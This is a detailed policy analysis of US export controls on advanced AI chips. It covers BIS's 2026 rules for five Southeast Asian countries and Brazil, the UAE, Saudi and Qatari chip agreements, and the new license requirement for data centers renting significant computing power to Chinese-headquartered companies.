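Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, and some parts would have applied only from January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced just before the first deadline that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule 18 months later, in its November 2026 rule, and removed the classification for model weights. BIS now has detailed controls on the chips in an American-owned data center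 abroad, but no longer has a dedicated control on the models stored there, which may be worth more than the chips.

### Licenses for five countries, and the exception for American companies

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips sold to an acceptable buyer end up with an unacceptable one. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

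*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule came out while US policymakers were scrutinizing Megaspeed, a company with a reported $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. More unusually, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both ordering the rule and drafting it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

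The exception for recipients with a US headquarters or an American ultimate parent depends on reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must do the reporting. A server maker therefore reports its shipments to Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary, while an American cloud company that sends its own machines from Virginia to Johor is the exporter and reports on itself.

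The exception gives American owners a considerable advantage in growing markets such as Johor and Jakarta. They can install new chips as soon as the manufacturer delivers them, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license, wait and possibly accept conditions, and may lose customers in the meantime. Like the Diffusion Rule's universal status, the exception favors companies based on where they are headquartered, but BIS's summary gives reporting as the condition and mentions no limit on how much computing power a company may place in a country.

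The preference makes sense if the main danger is resale. An American hyperscaler buys chips to run them and has little reason to sell them secretly. It has executives, property and bank accounts that American courts can reach, and it depends on BIS for permission to ship to other countries. BIS can't easily enter a data center in Johor, but if servers go missing there, investigators can demand the records at the company's headquarters without asking Malaysia.

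But the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect sign of who controls the chips. The exception covers an American company that owns its whole site in Johor, but it also covers one that leases its building and so shares physical control with a landlord. It also assumes, but does not require, that the Malaysian government will leave the owner in charge.

If a local company owns the chips and an American company rents them, the exception probably does not apply. The EAR define an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a tenant working over a network does not receive the chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS took a related view in 2009 and 2014, when it held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The exception therefore gives local companies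 and their American customers a reason to put the chips in the American company's name. This would improve American legal control, but how much it improved practical control would depend on who staffed the site.

The American company also has to keep ownership of the chips. If it sold the Johor servers to a Malaysian company, the sale would be an in-country transfer to a recipient the exception doesn't cover, so it would need a license. American companies may therefore find it harder to sell their used chips in these five countries, although they can still ship them home.

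The BIS exception for the five countries lets an American owner install chips in Malaysia without a license. It does not remove the new control on remote computing, so the owner may still need a license to give some customers remote access to those chips.

### What a violation can cost

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company or individual that willfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted upward for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlicensed shipment of AI servers worth $100 million could therefore bring a civil penalty of $200 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and that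 pending legislation could raise them further.

BIS used these powers against Seagate, a maker of computer storage, which agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licenses. Seagate made the drives abroad and had apparently believed that the foreign direct product rule did not cover them. BIS disagreed because the factories used equipment derived from American technology. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, so the penalty was far below the legal maximum. The settlement covered Seagate's Singapore company as well as its American one.

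BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of anything subject to the EAR. For a data center owner this would be much worse than a fine, because the owner could not buy new Nvidia chips abroad and suppliers would have to stop servicing its covered equipment. BIS imposed a five-year order on Seagate but suspended it on condition that the company complied with its settlement. BIS would probably be just as reluctant to use one against Amazon or Microsoft, because much of the American government and economy depends on their cloud services. Smaller companies have less of this protection. BIS can similarly cut off supplies to foreign companies outside the reach of American courts by adding them to the Entity List.

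An owner can reduce its penalty by reporting its own violation, and the May 2026 guidance reminded companies of that procedure. But many companies will have to interpret the rules with little help. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The dispute over the headquarters test is an example of the disagreements that can result.

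### How far BIS can inspect abroad

BIS monitors exported goods through end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer either before BIS grants a license, to see whether the business is real, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. BIS posts export control officers at a few embassies and consulates to do this work and relies on other American officials elsewhere. In 2024 it had roughly a dozen such officers, each responsible for a country or a whole region. That is a very small staff for checking goods of every kind, not just AI chips.

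The officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent and the company's cooperation. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin placing the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

Under the November 2026 rule, countries whose governments tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Malaysia and Singapore have a lot to lose from such measures, so they may well cooperate, while China can refuse much more easily.

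Even on a successful visit, an officer can confirm only that the chips are there that day, by counting racks and comparing serial numbers with the shipping records. The officer cannot tell who used them the night before or whether they will still be there next month, so BIS depends on the owner's customer records and usage logs. US authorities can compel an American owner to hand these over in the United States, but they may be unable to reach a local owner's records or its servers.

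## The Gulf agreements and their security conditions

Companies in the Gulf needed a license from BIS to get advanced AI chips, so BIS could ask in return for promises about who would run the data centers, who could use them and what American officials could inspect. The US government has made such agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In the UAE, it began with strict licenses for Microsoft. By July 2026 it was letting two Emirati companies buy chips without a license, at least until April 2027.

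### Microsoft's licenses and G42's ties to China

G42 was the natural partner for an American company in the UAE, but it also worried American officials most. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to that assessment, G42 had passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei that later helped improve China's PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered adding G42 to the Entity List.

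G42 moved toward the United States instead. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and early in 2024 G42 reported that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. These public statements by one company did not bind the rest of the UAE, where Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still doing business in 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

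When Microsoft bought its stake in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract between themselves that they drafted in close consultation with the US and UAE governments and with members of Congress from both parties. According to Microsoft, it commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and Know Your Customer (KYC) checks. Microsoft's account lists these subjects but does not reproduce the clauses.

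The US government was not formally a party to the contract, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out. If G42 broke it, Microsoft would have to take action against a company it partly owns. The government could apply pressure through export licenses. The Biden administration licensed Microsoft's first chips in the UAE, which Microsoft attributes to its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions. The Trump administration approved the larger second batch under updated safeguards. Smith called the conditions "very strict", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

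Oracle received a similar approval, but Emirati companies did not. American companies could use the chips in the UAE as long as they were accountable to BIS for them, and G42 could work with Microsoft without buying the chips itself. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says the Microsoft deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which also favored American operators.

According to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*, Smith said in early November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, and that he expected it to get direct access to the best American chips eventually. Smith was a director of G42 and the president of one of its shareholders, so he was well placed to know but hardly neutral. The approval came later that month.

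### The 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and UAE announced an AI cooperation framework centered on the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported, citing unnamed officials, that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies building data centers in the country would get the rest. The two sides were still negotiating at the time. More than a year later, Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* still described the quota only as reported.

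Just Security estimated that the full campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, equal to five years of the reported quota. At 5 gigawatts, that is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a ratio useful for comparing the agreements.

The UAE also promised to invest in the United States. Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions* describes a "matching investment provision for U.S. infrastructure" attached to the campus. Peng described the commitment more broadly: "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US" (quoted in *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Neither statement specifies whether the match is in dollars, megawatts or chips, or how soon it must follow. Senate Democrats had complained that the deals would take scarce chips from American developers,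 according to CEPA. Emirati money can pay for buildings and power plants in Texas, but it does little to relieve a chip shortage.

Neither government has publicly detailed the security conditions on the chips at Stargate UAE, beyond the limit on who may use the campus's computing power. Just Security listed what was still unknown in 2025: the physical and cybersecurity requirements, who could log in remotely, what information the US would receive, and what penalties it could impose. Just Security's particular concern was that if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies had only an exclusive right to rent their part of it, a single national project could one day take over all the chips on the site.

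The first approval for G42 itself covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it was reportedly due to receive. In November 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's approval still allows more computing power than Microsoft's licenses, which total the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, because a GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100. Even at a conservative rate of five A100s to one GB300, G42's approval is equivalent to 175,000 A100s.

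The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements on the day of the announcement, so some details may not have been settled by then.

G42 says it runs the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, and that this system has approval under BIS guidelines. In February 2026 it added an assurance framework with cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. In this kind of tracking, a chip typically signs messages with a secret key stored in its hardware, so a remote inspector can confirm that the same chip is still responding. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for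 economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. Helberg also called it a voluntary pilot, and a company can usually change a voluntary system without breaking any law.

According to Middle East AI News, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the framework.

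### The rule of July 10, 2026

Two months later, BIS replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a list of names. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the UAE from Country Groups D:4 and D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concern) to Group A:5, which consists mainly of close American allies. The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four international export control regimes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes.

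Moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have let almost anyone in the country receive chips without a license, because BIS was not enforcing its general chip license requirement for destinations in that group. BIS therefore kept a separate requirement just for the UAE. Shipping advanced AI chips there still requires a license unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives them) and all the end users are UAE government agencies or companies approved for chips in Supplement No. 8, a list that the rule adds to part 740 of the EAR.

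| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agency, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) or Core42, its cloud unit | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI or their subsidiaries | No |
| Other American companies, such as Anthropic | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |
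| State-owned companies and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |

Approval of an American company on the list covers all its subsidiaries, but the G42 entry names only one, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, the G42 unit providing Microsoft's new data center capacity, would probably need a license to receive chips in its own name. It may not need one if Microsoft installs its own servers in Khazna's building, because Microsoft would be the recipient.

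"All end users" does not seem to include remote tenants, because BIS does not treat them as recipients of the chips. A listed company can therefore probably serve unlisted tenants without losing its license-free status, but the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR still apply.

The government agencies and the American companies also gained access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers military items, some satellites and other sensitive goods. G42 and Core42 did not, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Microsoft can therefore use STA to import thermal imaging cameras to guard a data center in Abu Dhabi, but G42 cannot, even though it can import the AI chips freely.

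To join the list, a company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. BIS considers the company's compliance record, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the rule does not specify what an application must contain.

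BIS expects the rule to save exporters about 50 license applications a year, and values the saved paperwork at $950. BIS could also have attached conditions when reviewing each of those applications. The rule sets no security conditions of its own for license-free chips and doesn't limit their number. It also omits the reported quota, the four-fifths share for American companies and the matching investment, though BIS describes the new access as consistent with the 2025 framework.

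### G42's deadline and the dispute over MGX

G42's approval has an unusual time limit. In its explanation preceding the rule, BIS writes that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. The regulation itself provides only that their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

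BIS does not define "US company", which could mean a company incorporated in Delaware, one with its headquarters in the United States, or one with mostly American shareholders. Incorporation would give the US a claim over G42 based on nationality, so it could address orders to the company directly. American shareholders alone might change very little if Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, kept enough votes to appoint the board. The penalty for missing the deadline is mild, since G42 can apply again and expect an answer within 30 days.

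The rule's treatment of MGX, the Emirati state-backed investment company, attracted more attention in Washington. BIS left MGX off the list but added a sentence promising to "favorably review" license applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers. MGX had earlier used USD1, a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, meaning that the issuer keeps a dollar in reserve for each coin it sells, and the issuer can earn interest on those reserves. At 4% a year, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million annually.

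Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement a "corrupt deal" in a July statement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In an August letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she added that Emirati entities tied to the country's top intelligence official had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial and taken board seats. She also cited reported warnings from Commerce's own staff. In a separate letter, the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove questioned whether G42 has adequate safeguards against diversion to China and whether political influence affected the decision.

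The payments create an obvious conflict of interest, but they do not prove that it caused the rule. BIS gives other reasons, including the UAE's role in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. MGX also received less favorable treatment than G42. It still has to apply for licenses, so BIS can see each transaction and attach conditions to it, and for now MGX's chips may come with stricter terms than G42's.

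### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's agreement gives it less freedom than the UAE now has. During Trump's 2025 visit, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a $600 billion deal that included access to around 1 gigawatt of AI computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to Just Security. The November 2025 authorization let Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s under the same unpublished security and reporting conditions as G42.

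Saudi Arabia has no counterpart to Supplement No. 8, so chip shipments there still require licenses, even for American companies. In October 2026, Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips, more than the whole 2025 authorization. Newer chips draw more power, so the number may be lower, but Humain or its customer will probably need further licenses. Control of the customer's 50 megawatts depends more on who owns the chips than on who the customer is. If Humain owns them, the American company is only renting computing capacity.

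Qatar's agreement is the newest and the clearest about numbers. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. At the same 2 kilowatts per chip, the full amount would need about 600 megawatts.

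Two-thirds of the chips would thus be in American-run data centers, compared with the four-fifths reported for the UAE. Commerce's announcement uses the word "operated", so a Qatari company could own the building, and perhaps the chips too, as long as an American company ran the service. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the data centers as "owned by American companies", which would be a stronger condition.

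The deal has security requirements on physical access (who may enter the halls and touch the servers), remote access (who may use or administer the machines over a network) and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. BIS is to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". Commerce described the requirements as similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals, which is one of the few official clues about what G42 and Humain accepted in 2025.

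The Qatari numbers are upper limits. Commerce has agreed to authorize the chips but can spread the approvals over two years, and it can hold back later shipments if Qatar or QAI does not meet the terms. BIS gave up most of that leverage over the listed companies in the UAE.

### Which conditions are public, and what follows a breach

The public knows much more about the quantities in these agreements than about the security terms. The full UAE rule is public but contains hardly any security terms. The Qatari announcement lists three subjects without setting a standard for any of them. For example, it does not specify whether a Qatari engineer may repair a server without an American present, or how large a customer must be before the operator has to trace its owners.

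| Agreement | Public | Not public | If a company breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE licenses | Chip totals; general subjects of the conditions | License conditions | BIS can penalize Microsoft and refuse new licenses |
| G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | 35,000 chips each; "security and reporting" | The requirements themselves | BIS can penalize the company, revoke the approval or refuse further chips |
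| UAE rule, 2026 | The rule, the approved names, G42's expiry date | Any separate promises by G42 or the UAE | BIS can punish a prohibited use or amend the list |
| Qatar deal, 2026 | Chip limits; three subjects of the security terms | The detailed terms; the American operators | BIS can penalize the license holder and withhold the remaining chips |

BIS is the main inspector in every case. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE but must rely heavily on company reports. Microsoft has built its own compliance system, based on auditing standards, for its agreement with G42. G42's tracking could give American officials a more direct view, but under both systems the companies mostly check themselves.

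Violating a license condition violates the EAR and carries the usual penalties. But if G42 broke a voluntary promise by stopping its cryptographic tracking after July 2026, it would not necessarily violate any export rule, because its new chips arrive without license conditions. BIS could let the approval lapse in April or remove G42 sooner, although the rule explains how a company joins the list but not how one is removed. Conditions on the chips G42 bought under the 2025 license may well continue to bind it, so one data center could contain identical chips under different terms.

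### The arguments over the deals

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centers whatever Washington does, and that they should use American chips and American operators. The Trump administration has warned that blanket restrictions push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers, according to KSL. An American data center in Abu Dhabi runs on Nvidia hardware and serves American models, and its operator is headquartered within reach of US courts. A Huawei cluster would give the US none of these advantages. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) also argues that whichever side has more computing power will make better AI, so the United States should add its partners' capacity to its own.

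The first argument has a weak point, because China had very few AI chips to sell. Just Security reported in 2025 that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was expected to make around 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips that year, and Chinese customers wanted more than that. The UAE's reported quota was 500,000 better chips a year. The Gulf states could threaten to buy some Chinese equipment, but China could not have supplied a campus as large as Abu Dhabi's.

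Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It argues that because only the United States could provide these chips at scale, Washington could make continued access depend on concessions from the Gulf states. That is a good reason to sell in stages and with conditions, but it does little to justify the July rule, which removed the stages for the listed companies.

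Critics worry that bargaining power passes to the host country as the chips arrive, because the host then has the machines and the American companies have billions of dollars invested there. Just Security noted in 2025 that a dissatisfied Gulf government could freeze its payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. An unnamed US official had suggested that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the UAE.

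The US keeps some power as long as the Gulf states want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but the approval list makes it harder to use. BIS could once delay a license without announcing it, as it did for months while it deliberated over G42's first purchase. To stop a listed company now, BIS would have to change a published rule against a named partner, and the UAE would treat that as a diplomatic dispute.

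The delays hurt companies. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, welcomed the July rule as a way to keep supportive countries within the American technology ecosystem, according to The Edge Singapore. G42 is a major Cerebras customer, so Cerebras has a direct interest in quicker approvals. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected "inaccurate" commentary on the change and argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

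Leber and colleagues disagree with Al Kaissi, arguing that the US gave up its control over the UAE's chips for almost nothing, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia. They also warn that American officials now have less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf. G42's promise to become American could partly answer this objection, but only if it changes who controls the company. In November 2026, the UAE and Qatar joined the United States and other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The declaration sets out a "common understanding" and proposes working groups, a much weaker commitment than a right to inspect.

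In August, Leber and colleagues warned that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE, because those limits had existed only as license conditions. The November 2026 rule on remote computing for Chinese-headquartered companies partly addresses this criticism. It is an end-use control, and Supplement No. 8 does not exempt listed companies from end-use controls, so G42 probably needs a license again if it wants new chips for Chinese-headquartered customers. A Chinese tenant that rents too little to count as significant may still fall outside the rule.

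The secrecy of the terms is harder to defend. US law keeps individual license applications confidential, and publishing the exact layout of a data center's defenses would help an attacker, but Commerce could publish the security standards without the layouts. The Middle East Institute supports the Gulf deals but urges Commerce to publish the security requirements. Other governments that want American chips would then know what to offer, and outsiders could judge whether G42, Humain and QAI had accepted the same terms.

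The UAE may not fully use its new access for some time. Leber and colleagues expect companies to invest slowly while the war with Iran continues, and they note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the American hyperscalers. They also consider the rule vulnerable to a change of US leadership. BIS adopted it without seeking public comment, and a later administration could probably withdraw it the same way.

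## Controls on who may rent US chips overseas

Customers who rent computing power receive a trained model or its outputs while the chips stay in the data center, so until late 2026 most rentals fell outside US export law. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy H100s anywhere outside the United States could rent thousands of them in Malaysia without one, in some cases from an American operator. Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, now requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country.

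### Why renting escaped the export rules

The EAR apply to hardware, software and technology that one party can transfer to another. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, so the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 left cloud computing outside the EAR. BIS treated hosted software similarly. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

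This position was reasonable when the main worry was the hardware itself. A tenant can't resell a rented server, take it apart or move it to a weapons laboratory. But a long lease is nearly as good as a purchase for a company that wants to train an AI model, because it needs the chips only until training ends and can then copy the model weights home over the network.

BIS had some authority over rentals before the new rule. In May 2025 it warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese-headquartered customer, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. It probably stopped few rentals, because a cloud company rarely knows what a customer will do with a model before it is trained.

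### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Outsiders know about these rentals mostly from press reports. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data center in Malaysia run by a Malaysian operator. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had rented about 2,400 chips.

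The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center whose customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm. Neither Indosat nor Aolani is American, so the US government's only control over these sites came through the chips.

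Oracle is the main American operator in such reports. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, reported in 2025 that Oracle was leasing a lot of data center space in Johor and that ByteDance was the main customer. Oracle would be leasing only the buildings, so it would still control the servers and customer accounts. Oracle has a commercial reason to keep its customers' names and chip counts private, so the scale of the arrangement is less certain than its existence.

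US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Megaspeed broke rules that have existed for years if it sent chips to China without a license, but it may have broken none if it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers. Investigators therefore have to establish both where the chips are and who used them. The November rule does not give Megaspeed as its cause, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

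The reported cases are large, but they don't provide an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS has not provided one either, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. Without a starting figure, it will be hard to tell whether the rule has reduced the rentals.

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS used an end-use control, which attaches the license requirement to the chips, instead of declaring that renting is exporting. An exporter, re-exporter or in-country transferor needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to or for a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Group D:5 or Macau. The words "to or for" also cover a contractor in Singapore that trains a model on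 a Chinese company's behalf. BIS describes the prohibited access as "direct or indirect".

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, and related hardware, software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content can fall outside the regulations, but the control removes this allowance for sellers that know of a prohibited use.

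The restrictions apply to a data center anywhere, including Frankfurt or Johor, if the tenant is Chinese, although Johnson describes them as applying to data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. American companies must comply too, even in the five countries where they can install chips without a license if they file reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

Suppose an American cloud company orders 5,000 Nvidia GB300s for a site in Johor. If it has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing, the shipment requires a license. If it has no prospective Chinese customer, it can install the chips and file its reports. If a Chinese customer then asks to rent 1,000 of the chips six months later, agreeing would be an in-country transfer, so the cloud company needs a license before it opens the account.

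For these later changes, BIS puts the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", whether or not that party took part in the original export. This could cause trouble at sites with divided ownership. If a Malaysian company owns the chips and an American company runs the service, both have reason to worry about a new Chinese tenant. Their contract should specify which of them applies to BIS and which can refuse the customer.

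BIS will review license applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. By contrast, the January 2026 rule on sales to China kept a presumption of denial on certain chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China. On paper, a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary may therefore have a better chance of renting those chips than of buying them. BIS had published no record of decisions under the new section by early December, so the standard it applies in practice is unknown.

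### Existing tenants and the February deadline

A data center that was supplying significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before the rule appeared has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license. BIS says an operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions".

The threat is oddly indirect, given that BIS can fine a company twice the value of a transaction. The likely reason is that an operator whose chips and tenant were both in place before November has not exported or transferred anything since, so BIS may have no clear violation to punish. It can still refuse the operator's next order. That threat would be serious for an operator that has to buy new chips every year or two to stay competitive, but much less so for one that planned to run its existing chips until they wore out.

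Under Section 744.24, Oracle or any other American company with a large Chinese tenant in Southeast Asia therefore has four realistic choices: apply for a license, shrink the contract, end it, or show that the work is exempt. Foreign operators have the same choices, but American companies usually buy chips for many countries at once, so they have more to lose from a general restriction.

The rule also includes BIS's claims about whether earlier deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions has a good answer to any claim that ordinary rentals were unlawful at the time, because BIS had told the industry the opposite. Its answer would be weaker if the tenant was on the Entity List or the operator knew of a military use.

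### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut called sparsity that skips zeros. Each chip therefore performs 15,000 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 60,000. Two hundred chips, or a little less than three racks, reach the threshold.

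| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | 200 |

The threshold will become stricter in practice as chips improve, unless BIS raises it. Nvidia has advertised that each chip in its Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, can perform 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when a model is answering users. If BIS accepted that figure for calculating TPP, 60 chips would reach the threshold, fewer than Nvidia puts in one rack.

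All the reported rentals in Southeast Asia would be well above the threshold. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times the threshold, and even the 2,400 chips used by the engineers with the suitcases would be about three times the threshold if they were H100s.

A tenant just below the threshold can still train smaller models, adapt existing ones and serve a moderate number of users. TPP measures speed, so the limit appears to apply to how much capacity a tenant has at once, not how many hours it uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. It used 2,048 chips and finished in about two months. With 759 chips, the same work would take about five months. The largest training runs have grown a great deal since V3's release in December 2024, so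 the threshold should be an obstacle to training a leading model in 2027.

BIS also tried to stop operators from splitting a large rental among several buildings. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A hyperscaler's cloud region works this way. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s in each of two linked halls, the total is 800 and the operator needs a license. Chips in two unconnected halls, or from two operators that don't know about each other, might not count together, even though the customer can use both.

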